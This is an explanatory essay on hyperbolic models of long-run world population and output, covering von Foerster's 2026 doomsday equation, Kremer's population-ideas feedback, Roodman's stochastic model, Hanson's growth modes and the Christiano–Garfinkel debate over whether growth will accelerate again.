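# Hyperbolic growth of world output and the finite-time singularity

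## A curve that reaches infinity on a date, and Christiano's argument from it

Hyperbolic growth speeds up as the quantity gets larger, fast enough that the curve reaches infinity on a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Hyperbolic curves fit the usual estimates of human population and the world economy over thousands of years fairly well, though researchers disagree about how reliable the estimates are. Neither population nor the economy is accelerating now. In 2017 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published a post, "Hyperbolic growth", arguing that the long record is a reason to expect the acceleration to resume.

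The usual measure of the world economy is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. If GWP grows at a steady annual rate g, its doubling time is ln 2 / g years. That is about 69 years at a growth rate of 1% and 23 years at 3%, which is roughly the recent rate.

Under exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant. In *News just in*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) gives the standard example of bacteria in ideal conditions, which double every few hours. A large colony has the same percentage growth rate as a small one. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

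### The equation and its arithmetic

Let y be the size of the economy (or the population) and t the time in years. Hyperbolic growth follows the equation

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

where s is a constant that sets the overall speed. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s · y^B. The exponent B, the scale exponent, measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, size drops out and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. If B is 0.5, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 41%.

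Some authors use "hyperbolic" only for B = 1. Garfinkel (2020) mostly uses it that way in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. The economist David Roodman objected in the comments that the important question is whether B is above 0. Any positive value produces a singularity, though a smaller one produces it later.

The solution of the equation shows why:

y(t) = [B · s · (T − t)]^(−1/B)

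As t approaches the date T, the bracket shrinks to zero, and because the power is negative, y goes to infinity. Rearranging, and using g for the present growth rate, gives the time left:

T − t = 1 / (B · g)

So the forecast depends only on the exponent and today's growth rate, g. The size of the economy matters only through its effect on g.

| Growth rate now | B | First doubling | Second | Third | Years to infinity |
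|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 50 years | 25 | 12.5 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 59 years | 41 | 29 | 200 |
| 3% | 1 | 17 years | 8 | 4 | 33 |
| 3% | 0.5 | 20 years | 14 | 10 | 67 |

Infinitely many doublings fit into 33 years because each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. With B = 1 that factor is one half. Starting from 1% growth, the doublings then take 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on, for a total of 100 years. With B = 0.5 the factor is about 0.71, so the times shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum. The sum is infinite only at B = 0, where the factor is exactly 1, and then there is no singularity.

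### Friday, 13 November 2026

The most famous fit of such a curve is to world population rather than output. In *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his coauthors Mora and Amiot collected 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958.

Population models of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles. The three authors argued that a species whose members communicate may be different, because they can form coalitions until the whole population in effect plays a single game against nature. A bigger coalition may play better, so the growth rate should rise with population. They modelled the growth rate as a power of population and fitted the exponent to the data by least squares, which gave B ≈ 1.01 in the notation above. The curve's root-mean-square error against the population estimates was about 7%.

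The fitted singularity was the year 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The 0.87 falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, and pointed to the error bound. Von Foerster and his co-authors also playfully estimated that Charlemagne, given the equation and the evidence of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the same curve reaches a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so the law cannot hold at every scale in that direction either.

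They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" before they starved. Technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations, they argued, and could do so for a few more.

The date has now passed. World population was about 3 billion when the paper appeared. The UN estimate for 2025 is 8.2 billion, and the UN's food agency counts 800 million more people than in 2015, according to Sputnik's *联合国粮农组织：2015年以来全球人口增长8亿* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet. That is growth of about 1% a year. For the start of 2025, von Foerster's formula gives about 96 billion people and growth of 53% a year.

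The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's projections stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, about halfway to doomsday, population was slightly above the projection. But population can stay close to a projected curve for years after its growth rate has fallen below the curve's. By 1993 the formula implied growth of 2.9% a year. Actual growth averaged about 1.5% from 1960 to 2025, almost exactly the rate the formula gives for late 1960. An exponential curve with that constant rate would have predicted population much better. The UN now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

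Cohen faults von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is right about the equation but a little hard on the paper, which described only what would happen if population kept growing as it had for two millennia. The paper ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring families down to just above two children. It is unclear how seriously von Foerster meant any of it. Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek and thinks its author never expected a singularity. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, finds the intention harder to pin down, because von Foerster defended the article in print without ever breaking character and then never wrote about population again.

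Even on the generous reading, the episode is awkward for anyone who extrapolates a hyperbola. The curve fit two thousand years of data well and held for a few decades more, but nothing in that record indicated when the condition behind it would stop holding.

### What a predicted infinity can mean

No population or economy can become infinite, so the curve must fail before T. That alone is a weak objection to using it, because steady exponential growth is also physically impossible over a long enough period. Growth of 3% a year for a thousand years would multiply output about seven trillion times. Vinding's *The future of growth* (2017) argues on these grounds that growth rates must eventually decline, whatever happens before then. The important question is how far the growth rate climbs before it declines.

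A singularity date is better read as a restatement of the present growth rate. If B is 1 and the economy grows at 3%, the formula puts infinity 33 years away. If growth stays at 3% for a decade, the formula still puts infinity 33 years away, so the date has slipped by ten years. The remaining time shrinks only if growth accelerates. A missed date therefore means that the acceleration stopped, though it may not have stopped for good.

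The same equation can also produce decline if it includes a constant rate of loss, d, for worn-out capital or exhausted land, so that the growth rate becomes s · y^B − d. Gains and losses then cancel at a threshold size. An economy above that size grows ever faster, while one below it shrinks, which lowers the gains further. Roodman's essay for the funder Open Philanthropy treats implosion as a serious possibility, in which the world crosses environmental thresholds or the creative process that drives growth gets out of control. He thinks a mixture of explosive and implosive tendencies is more likely than either alone.

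### The same pattern in output

World output has grown because output per person has risen as well as population. The research group AI Impacts studied total output in *Historical economic growth trends*, using the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world GDP. DeLong built the older figures from population estimates and admittedly crude guesses at income per head. AI Impacts found them plausible but did not examine them in depth.

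Growth rates in these data range over five orders of magnitude, which rules out one constant rate for all of history. AI Impacts estimates that doubling the size of the world economy multiplied its absolute growth, the amount added each year, by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, or roughly 2.8 to 3.4. Under exponential growth the factor would be 2. Absolute growth is proportional to y^(1+B), so the estimate implies a B between 0.5 and 0.75. AI Impacts also describes growth rates as rising roughly linearly with size, but this is a looser description, since a linear rise would mean B = 1 and a factor of 4. At 1% growth, AI Impacts puts the singularity about 200 years away, which matches B = 0.5. With B = 0.75 it would be 133 years away.

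The predicted date varies considerably with the period used to estimate the growth rate. Growth between the years 0 and 500 implies a singularity somewhere between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies one in about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies one in the later twentieth century. The hyperbolic view gets some support from the fact that such distant periods give dates within the same few centuries. But the later twentieth century has also passed without a singularity. AI Impacts explains that growth fell well behind the trend during that century and slowed over the most recent fifty years in its data.

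AI Impacts still does not reject the trend. It grants that an infinite economy "seems impossible", but argues that today's growth rates are far above any before the industrial revolution, and that this history is at least consistent with another very large change. It leaves open how much weight the long trend deserves relative to the recent one.

### Christiano's bet

In "Hyperbolic growth", Christiano observes that over thousands of years the world economy has grown faster as it has grown larger. He accepts that growth has slowed in recent decades, but concludes that acceleration is still more likely, because the slowdown is short compared with the history before it.

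He made the same case in 2020 in the comments on Garfinkel's essay, quoting a short post in which he had written that growth had been slowing for forty years but "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing". He argued there that acceleration comes somewhat at random, on a timescale roughly determined by the current growth rate. He concluded that a forecaster should count time in doublings of output rather than in years, and give each new doubling a significant chance of bringing faster growth.

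This premise is weaker than a fitted hyperbola, and probably safer. It does not require an exact value of B, a date, or even smooth acceleration, since a few big jumps separated by flat stretches would support the same bet.

Counting in doublings, however, makes the slowdown stronger evidence against the trend. When the economy grew at 0.1% a year, forty years without acceleration was about 6% of one doubling and would have meant nothing. At 3%, forty years is 1.7 doublings. Had the hyperbolic trend held over those forty years, an economy that began at 3% would have ended them growing at about 7.5% with B = 0.5. With B = 1, it would have reached the singularity after 33 years. Growth slowed instead. Christiano concedes that decades of stagnation should raise the probability of more stagnation. But two doublings or so is still too small a sample to conclude with confidence that the pattern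 has ended.

Christiano's conclusion is also milder than "smart money" might suggest. He thinks renewed acceleration is the single most likely path, but agrees that any specific path is unlikely. When asked whether historical extrapolation points to a takeoff soon, he answers "maybe, maybe not". He considers even that an important correction, because many people assume without much argument that the future will resemble the recent past. Once they drop that assumption, he says, they should look at what is actually happening in technology.

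How much the slowdown weakens the bet therefore depends on its cause. A random lull would barely affect the argument, but a broken mechanism would be much more serious. AI Impacts could not tell whether the historical speed-up came from the size of the economy or the size of the population. If it came from population, we should expect a deep slowdown, because birth rates fall as countries grow rich, and raising more children could not make an economy double every ten years. AI Impacts adds that this limit might not apply if machines can substitute for human labour.

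## The loop from people to ideas to output, and how it broke

The best-known explanation that runs through population is the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It combines two older assumptions.

One is about ideas, which economists call nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Many farmers can use the same plough design, for example, even though only one can use a particular plough at a time. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many ideas, and everybody can use all of them.

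The other assumption comes from Malthus. When income rises above subsistence, population grows, and the land gets more crowded until income per person falls back to subsistence. Better technology eventually supports more people at the old standard of living.

### Deriving the hyperbola

Let A be the level of technology and p the population. Land is fixed, so output is

Y = A · p^α

where α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. The remainder, 1 − α, is land's share of output. Income per person is A · p^(α−1). In a Malthusian world this stays constant, which means

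p ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

With a land share of one third the exponent is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

If the growth rate of A is proportional to p, then the growth rate of p is too, and it is three times as high. This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, almost exactly the exponent that von Foerster found by curve fitting. Since income per person is constant, total output is proportional to population and follows the same curve.

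In the model, the population that matters for a country's growth is everyone whose ideas can reach it, even after a long delay. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology that other countries invented. As long as ideas can travel, the model does not predict that populous countries grow faster, so it is consistent with China and India having enormous populations and not growing unusually fast.

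### What if ideas get harder to find?

The derivation assumes that a given population always improves technology by the same percentage each year. Perhaps the easy discoveries come first. Then the growth rate of A is proportional to p · A^(−β), where β measures how quickly research gets harder. At β = 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that a given population can achieve. Substituting A ∝ p^(1−α) gives

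B = 1 − β(1 − α)

| β | B if land's share is one third | B if land's share is one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 3.1 | −0.03 | 0.69 |

Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of land's share, and uses one tenth in an example where capital also contributes to output.

The last row uses an estimate for the modern United States. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) argue that research is getting harder almost everywhere they look. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, they compare growth in total factor productivity (the part of output that more labour and capital cannot explain) with the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. In the 2017 working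 paper, they found that the effective number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had fallen by a bit less than half. Growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

β is the rate of that decline, roughly 5% a year, divided by productivity growth of about 1.5%. It was 3.4 in the working paper and is 3.1 in the published version. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gets 4.0 after adjusting research spending for consumer prices instead of skilled wages.

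With β at 3.1 and a land share of one third, more people still produce more ideas and more ideas still feed more people, but growth is roughly exponential rather than hyperbolic. If the land share is one tenth, the same β gives strongly hyperbolic growth. Whether the loop produces a singularity therefore depends on β and the land share, and nobody has measured either for the ancient world.

A modern β is probably a poor guide to the distant past. It describes paid research, which hardly anyone did for most of history. Improvements came from farmers and craftsmen as they worked. Even today β varies from 0.2 for computer chips to about 7 on one measure of corn yields. Kremer arrived at only 0.6 by assuming that B had been 1 historically and that modern technology grows by 2% a year when population grows by 1%, with each person becoming slightly more inventive as population rises. Most of the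 gap comes from how one counts research effort. US research spending, adjusted for wages, has grown by more than 4% a year, much faster than population.

Because growth accelerated, it is reasonable to infer that β was lower in the past. But this inference uses the historical record to support the model, so the model cannot also count as independent support for the record.

### Kremer's two tests

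Kremer first compared population with its subsequent growth over 37 periods, from one million BC to 1990. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to the origin, as the model requires.

Kremer then let the exponent B vary and stopped the data at 1960, before birth rates fell worldwide. He estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112, when he gave longer periods more weight, and at 0.91 when he weighted all periods equally. The basic model cannot produce a B above 1 unless people become more inventive in larger populations, but 1.22 is only about two standard errors above 1, and Kremer advises treating the estimates with caution.

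In these data, population growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. It was less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Garfinkel disputes whether estimates for such early periods can support conclusions like this. Kremer argues that random errors should bias the results against the model. If a population estimate is too low, growth over the following period looks too high, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. This argument doesn't cover systematic errors. Roodman objects that the regression leaves out how a shock within one period affects later growth, and so may make extreme outcomes look too rare.

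A bigger problem is that something else could have caused both population and its growth rate to rise over time. In his other test, Kremer tried to avoid this problem by comparing places.

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should therefore have advanced faster during the roughly 11,500 years before Columbus.

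The technological ranking in 1500 matches. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had cities and agriculture, and then by mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania lacked even some Australian tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If all orderings were equally likely, the chance of this one would be 1 in 24 for the four surviving regions and 1 in 120 for all five.

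Kremer also calculated what the B = 1 model predicts for population density, after choosing the speed of growth to match the Old World:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that Australia had about the same population density as Tasmania despite having over 100 times the area, because both populations were too small for the feedback to matter much. But it underpredicts density in the Americas by a factor of six, and it requires population to speed up growth more than six times as strongly as in the regression on world data. Its match for the Old World is also extremely sensitive to the assumed speed. Raising that speed by less than 1% would have produced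 an infinite population there before 1500.

The ranking is better evidence than the densities, but it covers only five cases, and a larger land area can bring advantages other than a larger population. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia, which might explain why farming arrived later in Australia even without a difference in population. He still counts the test in favour of Kremer's mechanism. That seems right, though the test supports the claim that more people meant more ideas much better than it supports any particular value of B.

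### Richer, but not more numerous

Kremer's fuller model also explains why the process ends. Population cannot respond instantly to better technology. With a land share of one third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income at subsistence. World population growth has never been much above 2.3% a year, enough to offset technological progress of a little under 0.8%. If technology improves faster than that, income per person rises.

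Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children, a change called the demographic transition. Economists offer several reasons, including the higher value of parents' time. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that new technology makes education more valuable, so parents raise fewer children and invest more in each.

Davidson dates the break to about 1880, when fertility in developed countries began falling even as incomes rose. Until then, more output had led to more people and therefore more ideas, whereas afterwards it led to richer and better educated people. Population kept growing, but extra output no longer caused extra population, so the feedback that had driven hyperbolic growth was gone.

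The turn came later for the world as a whole because death rates in poorer countries fell well before birth rates did. World population growth peaked at 2.3% in 1963, according to Our World in Data. Statistics Times' *World population* puts the expected rate for 2026 at 0.83%. The IISD, a sustainable development institute, reports that women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and that the average is below 2.1 in more than half of all countries. The decline has also been faster than demographers expected, and the United Nations (2024) projects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier.

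GWP growth peaked in the 1960s too, at around 5% a year. It averaged about 2.7% from 2015 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. Slower population growth directly accounts for about half of the drop, because total output is population times output per person.

The blogger Scott Alexander puts the turning point at 1960, in an essay that credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with Christiano. He plots the doubling time of the world economy against the number of years before 2020, both on logarithmic scales. Until about 1960, the points lie near a straight line heading for infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. Then doubling times stop shrinking. In his account, the industrial revolution barely shows up in total output, but it changed where the output went. The economy began to grow faster than people could reproduce, so the surplus became income. Machines took over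 much of human work, but "tractors can't invent things", and the supply of inventors stopped keeping up.

The bend looks sharper partly because time is measured backwards from 2020. With 2050 or 2100 as the reference year, the recent points bunch together and a straight line fits them better. Alexander answers that the same pattern appears in Christiano's plot of growth against the size of the economy, which has no reference year.

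World output did stop accelerating around 1960, but slowing population growth doesn't fully explain why. In the richest countries, output per person has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2% a year since about 1900, so acceleration at the technological frontier ended decades before world population growth peaked. The number of researchers in the United States also kept rising quickly after 1960. Alexander mentions this and adds that the easy discoveries were running out, which has to be much of the explanation.

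### Why growth then levels off or slows

Once output no longer produces people, the number of researchers has to come from outside the loop. If β were 0, a constant number would sustain constant growth, and the 23-fold increase since the 1930s should have made US productivity growth 23 times faster. It did nothing of the kind. Economists therefore turned to what they call semi-endogenous growth models, in which β is above 0. For technology to grow steadily in these models, research effort must also keep growing:

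growth rate of technology = growth rate of research effort / β

With β = 3.1 and research effort growing by 4.3% a year, technology grows by about 1.4% a year, close to the rate observed in the United States. If research effort grew by only 1% a year, technology growth would eventually settle at about 0.3%. Bloom and colleagues call this a "Red Queen" prediction, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place. They suggest that slower growth in research may have contributed to the recent productivity slowdown.

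If research effort stopped growing, technology growth would slow gradually. A growth rate that starts at g falls to g / (1 + βgt) after t years, so it halves in 1/(βg) years. Starting from 1.4% with β = 3.1, that takes about 23 years, and after a century the rate is below 0.3%. A rising share of the population doing research can delay this slowdown for a long time, but not forever.

Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth is ultimately what has sustained modern growth in income per person. Since population growth is slowing, he expects these models to imply slower income growth over this century.

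This is a problem for Christiano's practice of measuring time in doublings of output. In Kremer's model, each doubling makes the next acceleration more likely because it adds people who can have ideas. A doubling that only makes existing people richer has no such effect, so output could double this way several more times without bringing a new acceleration any closer, unless something other than people starts producing ideas.

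## What ten thousand years of data can show

A plain hyperbola like von Foerster's leaves out accidents such as plagues and lucky inventions. These push output off the curve, and the effects can last for centuries because a smaller economy also grows more slowly. Roodman therefore put random shocks into the growth equation itself. In his model, history is one of many paths that could have followed from the same starting point.

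### Adding luck to the equation

Roodman's equation is

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first bracket contains the usual feedback plus a constant rate of gain or loss, δ. The last term adds a random shock at every instant, and σ sets its size. Roodman chose this form for the shocks mainly because it makes the equation solvable.

X = Y^(−B) is easier to follow than output Y itself. As the economy grows, X shrinks, and infinite output corresponds to X = 0. Without shocks or depreciation, X falls in a straight line, by B · s a year, until it hits zero. With shocks, X fluctuates as it falls, and the singularity occurs when it first reaches zero. The mathematician William Feller studied this kind of process in 1951, and financial economists later adopted it.

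Roodman fitted the model to 36 estimates of GWP. The first is $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars for 10,000 BC, which assumes four million people at a subsistence income of $400 each. The last is $73.6 trillion for 2019. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time output grows about 3.5-fold.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) shows twenty simulated histories that start from the same point in 10,000 BC. One explodes by 3000 BC, while others still haven't by AD 5000. The actual record stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of such simulations.

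When the model starts from 2019 instead, the median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity possible rather than inevitable, but it made almost no difference.

The 10^−69 probability deserves very little weight because it holds only if the model is correct, and the chance that the model is wrong is much larger. In the comments on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano wrote that he trusts neither the probability nor the distribution of dates, because real history contains correlations that the model omits. He added that Roodman doesn't trust them either.

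The estimates also vary with the choice of data. Roodman's preferred version uses one observation per decade after 1950. With annual observations, B falls to 0.43. If the data start a million years ago, B is 0.52 with annual observations and 0.63 with one per decade, and the median explosion years are 2060 and 2041 respectively. In the annual version of that longer fit, early humans had a 98% chance that their economy would never take off.

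### Recent growth is too slow for the model

If B is 0.55 and infinity is 28 years away, the formula for the time left implies the world economy was growing at about 6.5% in 2019. But output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7% a year. The 6.5% figure ignores shocks and depreciation, but Davidson gets a similar answer from the full model, whose median prediction for growth in 2020 is 7%. The model predicts growth from the size of the economy, so a large economy growing slowly still gets a high forecast.

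Davidson forced the model to start from lower growth rates. The original gives a 50% chance that growth will reach 30% a year by 2043. Starting from 3.5% growth moves that date to about 2075, and starting from 2%, which is closer to growth in rich countries, moves it to 2110 or later. Davidson gives the adjusted versions more weight than the original, which seems right for a forecast of only the next few decades. He doesn't claim they are better models, since recent decades may have been unusually slow.

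The model also fits the nineteenth century poorly. Roodman predicted each data point by refitting the model to only the earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions. The four most recent points, all since 1990, were low. If the shocks were independent, as the model assumes, the misses should not cluster like this. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

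He doesn't read the singularity as a literal forecast. In his broader model, output depends on people, capital, skills and technology, and each of these grows when people reinvest output in it. The economy then almost never grows steadily, but either accelerates or decays. Textbook models get steady growth by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

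Roodman therefore takes the infinity as a sign of instability, which is why he allows for implosion as well as explosion. In one simulation he added natural resources that production uses up and sunlight slowly replenishes. Takeoff came roughly a thousand years earlier, but then the resources ran down and output collapsed to zero.

Davidson mainly objects that the model in effect assumes that more output still leads to more people, which stopped being true after the demographic transition. Roodman's broader model can accelerate even with a constant population, but Davidson thinks this requires parameter values that are hard to reconcile with the past century. He also disagrees that steady growth lacks a good explanation, since semi-endogenous models explain it as long as research effort keeps growing. These models can also produce the earlier acceleration if population responds to output.

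Roodman reports that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. But the number of researchers grew much faster than the population, so this is weak evidence against Davidson's preferred models.

If Davidson is right, the extrapolation becomes useful again only once higher output leads to more people, or to more of something that can do their work. The model can't predict when that will happen, because this feedback is one of its assumptions.

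### Three speeds instead of one curve

World output might also have grown at a few distinct rates. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits two million years of world output with three growth modes, each with its own constant rate.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | about 480-fold |
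| Farming | 909 years | about 245 times | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | more than 580-fold so far |

World output has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years. In Hanson's fit, industry is still taking over from farming. The formula that combines the two modes allows the change to be sharp or gradual. If x and y are the output of the old and new modes, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is the sum of the two, and the closer a gets to zero, the more gradual the transition. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for the switch to industry.

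In Hanson's preferred curve, the two modes contribute equally in 2020, so total growth that year is the average of their growth rates, or about 5.5%. That is also well above actual growth. Christiano points out in the comments on Garfinkel's essay that the recent slowdown is awkward for the separate-modes view too.

Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for the three modes and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the three modes have eight adjustable parameters, compared with three for a plain hyperbola and four for Roodman's model. Christiano argues that a model with twice as many parameters should fit much better whether or not it is true. When he fitted curves this way to simulated data, two spliced exponentials looked fine even though he knew the underlying growth was continuous and noisy.

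To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will be as much faster than industry as earlier modes were than their predecessors. Its doubling time would then be 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. A third ratio, which compares hunting with the growth of animal brains over the previous 550 million years, gives 2.1 weeks. In the abstract of his final version, Hanson describes a doubling time in days and says that the record only "weakly suggests" it. His later post *Testing My Growth Model* predicts that within a century or so the economy will shift, in less than five years, to doubling every month or faster.

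Three ratios are a tiny sample, and one of them isn't about economies, so their close agreement could easily be luck. The timing of the next growth mode is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. When Hanson refitted his model using only data up to 1900, it predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, but actual growth was 37-fold. He concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

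Roodman's main objection to separate growth modes is that they have no theory behind them. Taken literally, the separate-modes model implies that the seeds of the industrial revolution already existed two million years ago and took a long time to become visible.

He also points out that the modes don't remove the singularity. If each one lasts a similar number of doublings and runs over a hundred times faster than the last, infinitely many fit into a finite time. A smooth curve through Hanson's steps would have a B of about 0.9, which is steeper than Roodman's estimate. Hanson thinks, though, that physical limits would stop the series within a few decades of the next transition.

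### Where the early figures come from

Kremer, Hanson, AI Impacts and Roodman all rely on largely the same population estimates for the years since 10,000 BC, from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Kremer and Roodman used the atlas directly, while Hanson and AI Impacts used an output series that DeLong built on Kremer's figures. Their four results are therefore not independent confirmations of the pattern.

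Garfinkel found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. McEvedy and Jones were fairly candid about their methods: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

Roodman notes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but that scholars have copied and adjusted each other's numbers for decades, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use, puts the uncertainty at 25% either way for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

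Estimating output requires more guesswork. To fill gaps before 1500, Roodman assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, when incomes in Europe probably rose.

The figures before 10,000 BC are less reliable. Hanson used an estimate of half a million people for 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the source and found what looks like an arithmetic error, since the stated land area and population density imply almost ten million.

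Roodman tested how much the uncertainty matters by shifting all the figures up or down together, with the largest shifts for the oldest ones. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median explosion year between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the overall level of the ancient estimates. The test doesn't cover the possibility that one figure is badly wrong compared with its neighbours, which matters because the argument about growth before the industrial revolution depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1.

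### Was growth accelerating before 1700?

Everyone in this debate agrees that growth has been far faster since the industrial revolution. Garfinkel asked whether this continued an older acceleration or was a one-off change. To find out, he fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data up to 1700 and got a B between roughly −0.2 and 0.5.

That range excludes a B of 1. But Garfinkel accepted Roodman's objection that B only has to be above 0, and the result doesn't settle whether it is, because the range includes 0 and stops just short of Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel also used a simpler error term than Roodman did, and says the data are too poor for the regression to show much either way.

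Christiano thinks a regression on growth rates is the wrong test because it is so sensitive to noise. He prefers to compare growth over long periods. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000. Actual growth over those 10,000 years was far smaller, so growth must have sped up.

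Fivefold is somewhat high. Kremer's figures imply growth of about 3.5-fold by 1700, and projecting that backward gives roughly 1,500-fold growth for the earlier period. But his figures for that period show only about 40-fold growth, so the argument still holds if the data are right.

Christiano concedes that if the AD 1 figure is off by half, population might only have doubled by 1500. Projecting that rate back gives 100-fold growth between 10,000 BC and AD 1, which he finds much more plausible. Errors in the 10,000 BC figure could explain the gap between that and the 40-fold growth in the data. He provisionally accepts Garfinkel's view that the data from AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. He thinks this should make everyone more uncertain but barely changes the relative likelihood of smooth acceleration and sudden jumps.

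Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to how many people were alive. In several regions, these series show bursts of growth in different millennia, which the original papers usually attribute to intensive agriculture. Garfinkel considers these the best-grounded data available and thinks they count weakly against a steady hyperbolic trend. Roodman called this his favourite part of the essay and is open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes.

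Christiano is less convinced, because the bursts don't line up with any one event and look to him like the product of a smooth but noisy process. He also doubts that radiocarbon counts can track population while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel himself estimates about a one-in-three chance that these series are almost useless for settling the question.

Garfinkel had also included genetic estimates of past population. A commenter pointed out that these measure "effective" population size, which depends on genetic diversity and can fall while the number of people rises. Garfinkel agreed that they probably can't show how total population changed.

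With data this poor, the conclusion depends heavily on which explanation seemed more plausible beforehand. Garfinkel leans towards a one-off transition, partly because most prominent economic historians seem to. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions of the industrial revolution, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made little technological progress. Farming societies also got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, which limited growth in a way that coal later did not.

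Christiano replies that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel answers that they do seem to have changed within the same few centuries, even if nobody has a satisfying explanation.

Christiano also argues that the data since 1500, which are better than the earlier data, fit continuous acceleration well and three exponentials very poorly. Garfinkel doesn't think these data can settle the matter, because a transition lasting a few centuries would show acceleration too. The period is also unusual because crops such as maize and potatoes reached the Old World from the Americas at its start and probably caused much of the population growth that followed.

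### If the smooth curve is wrong

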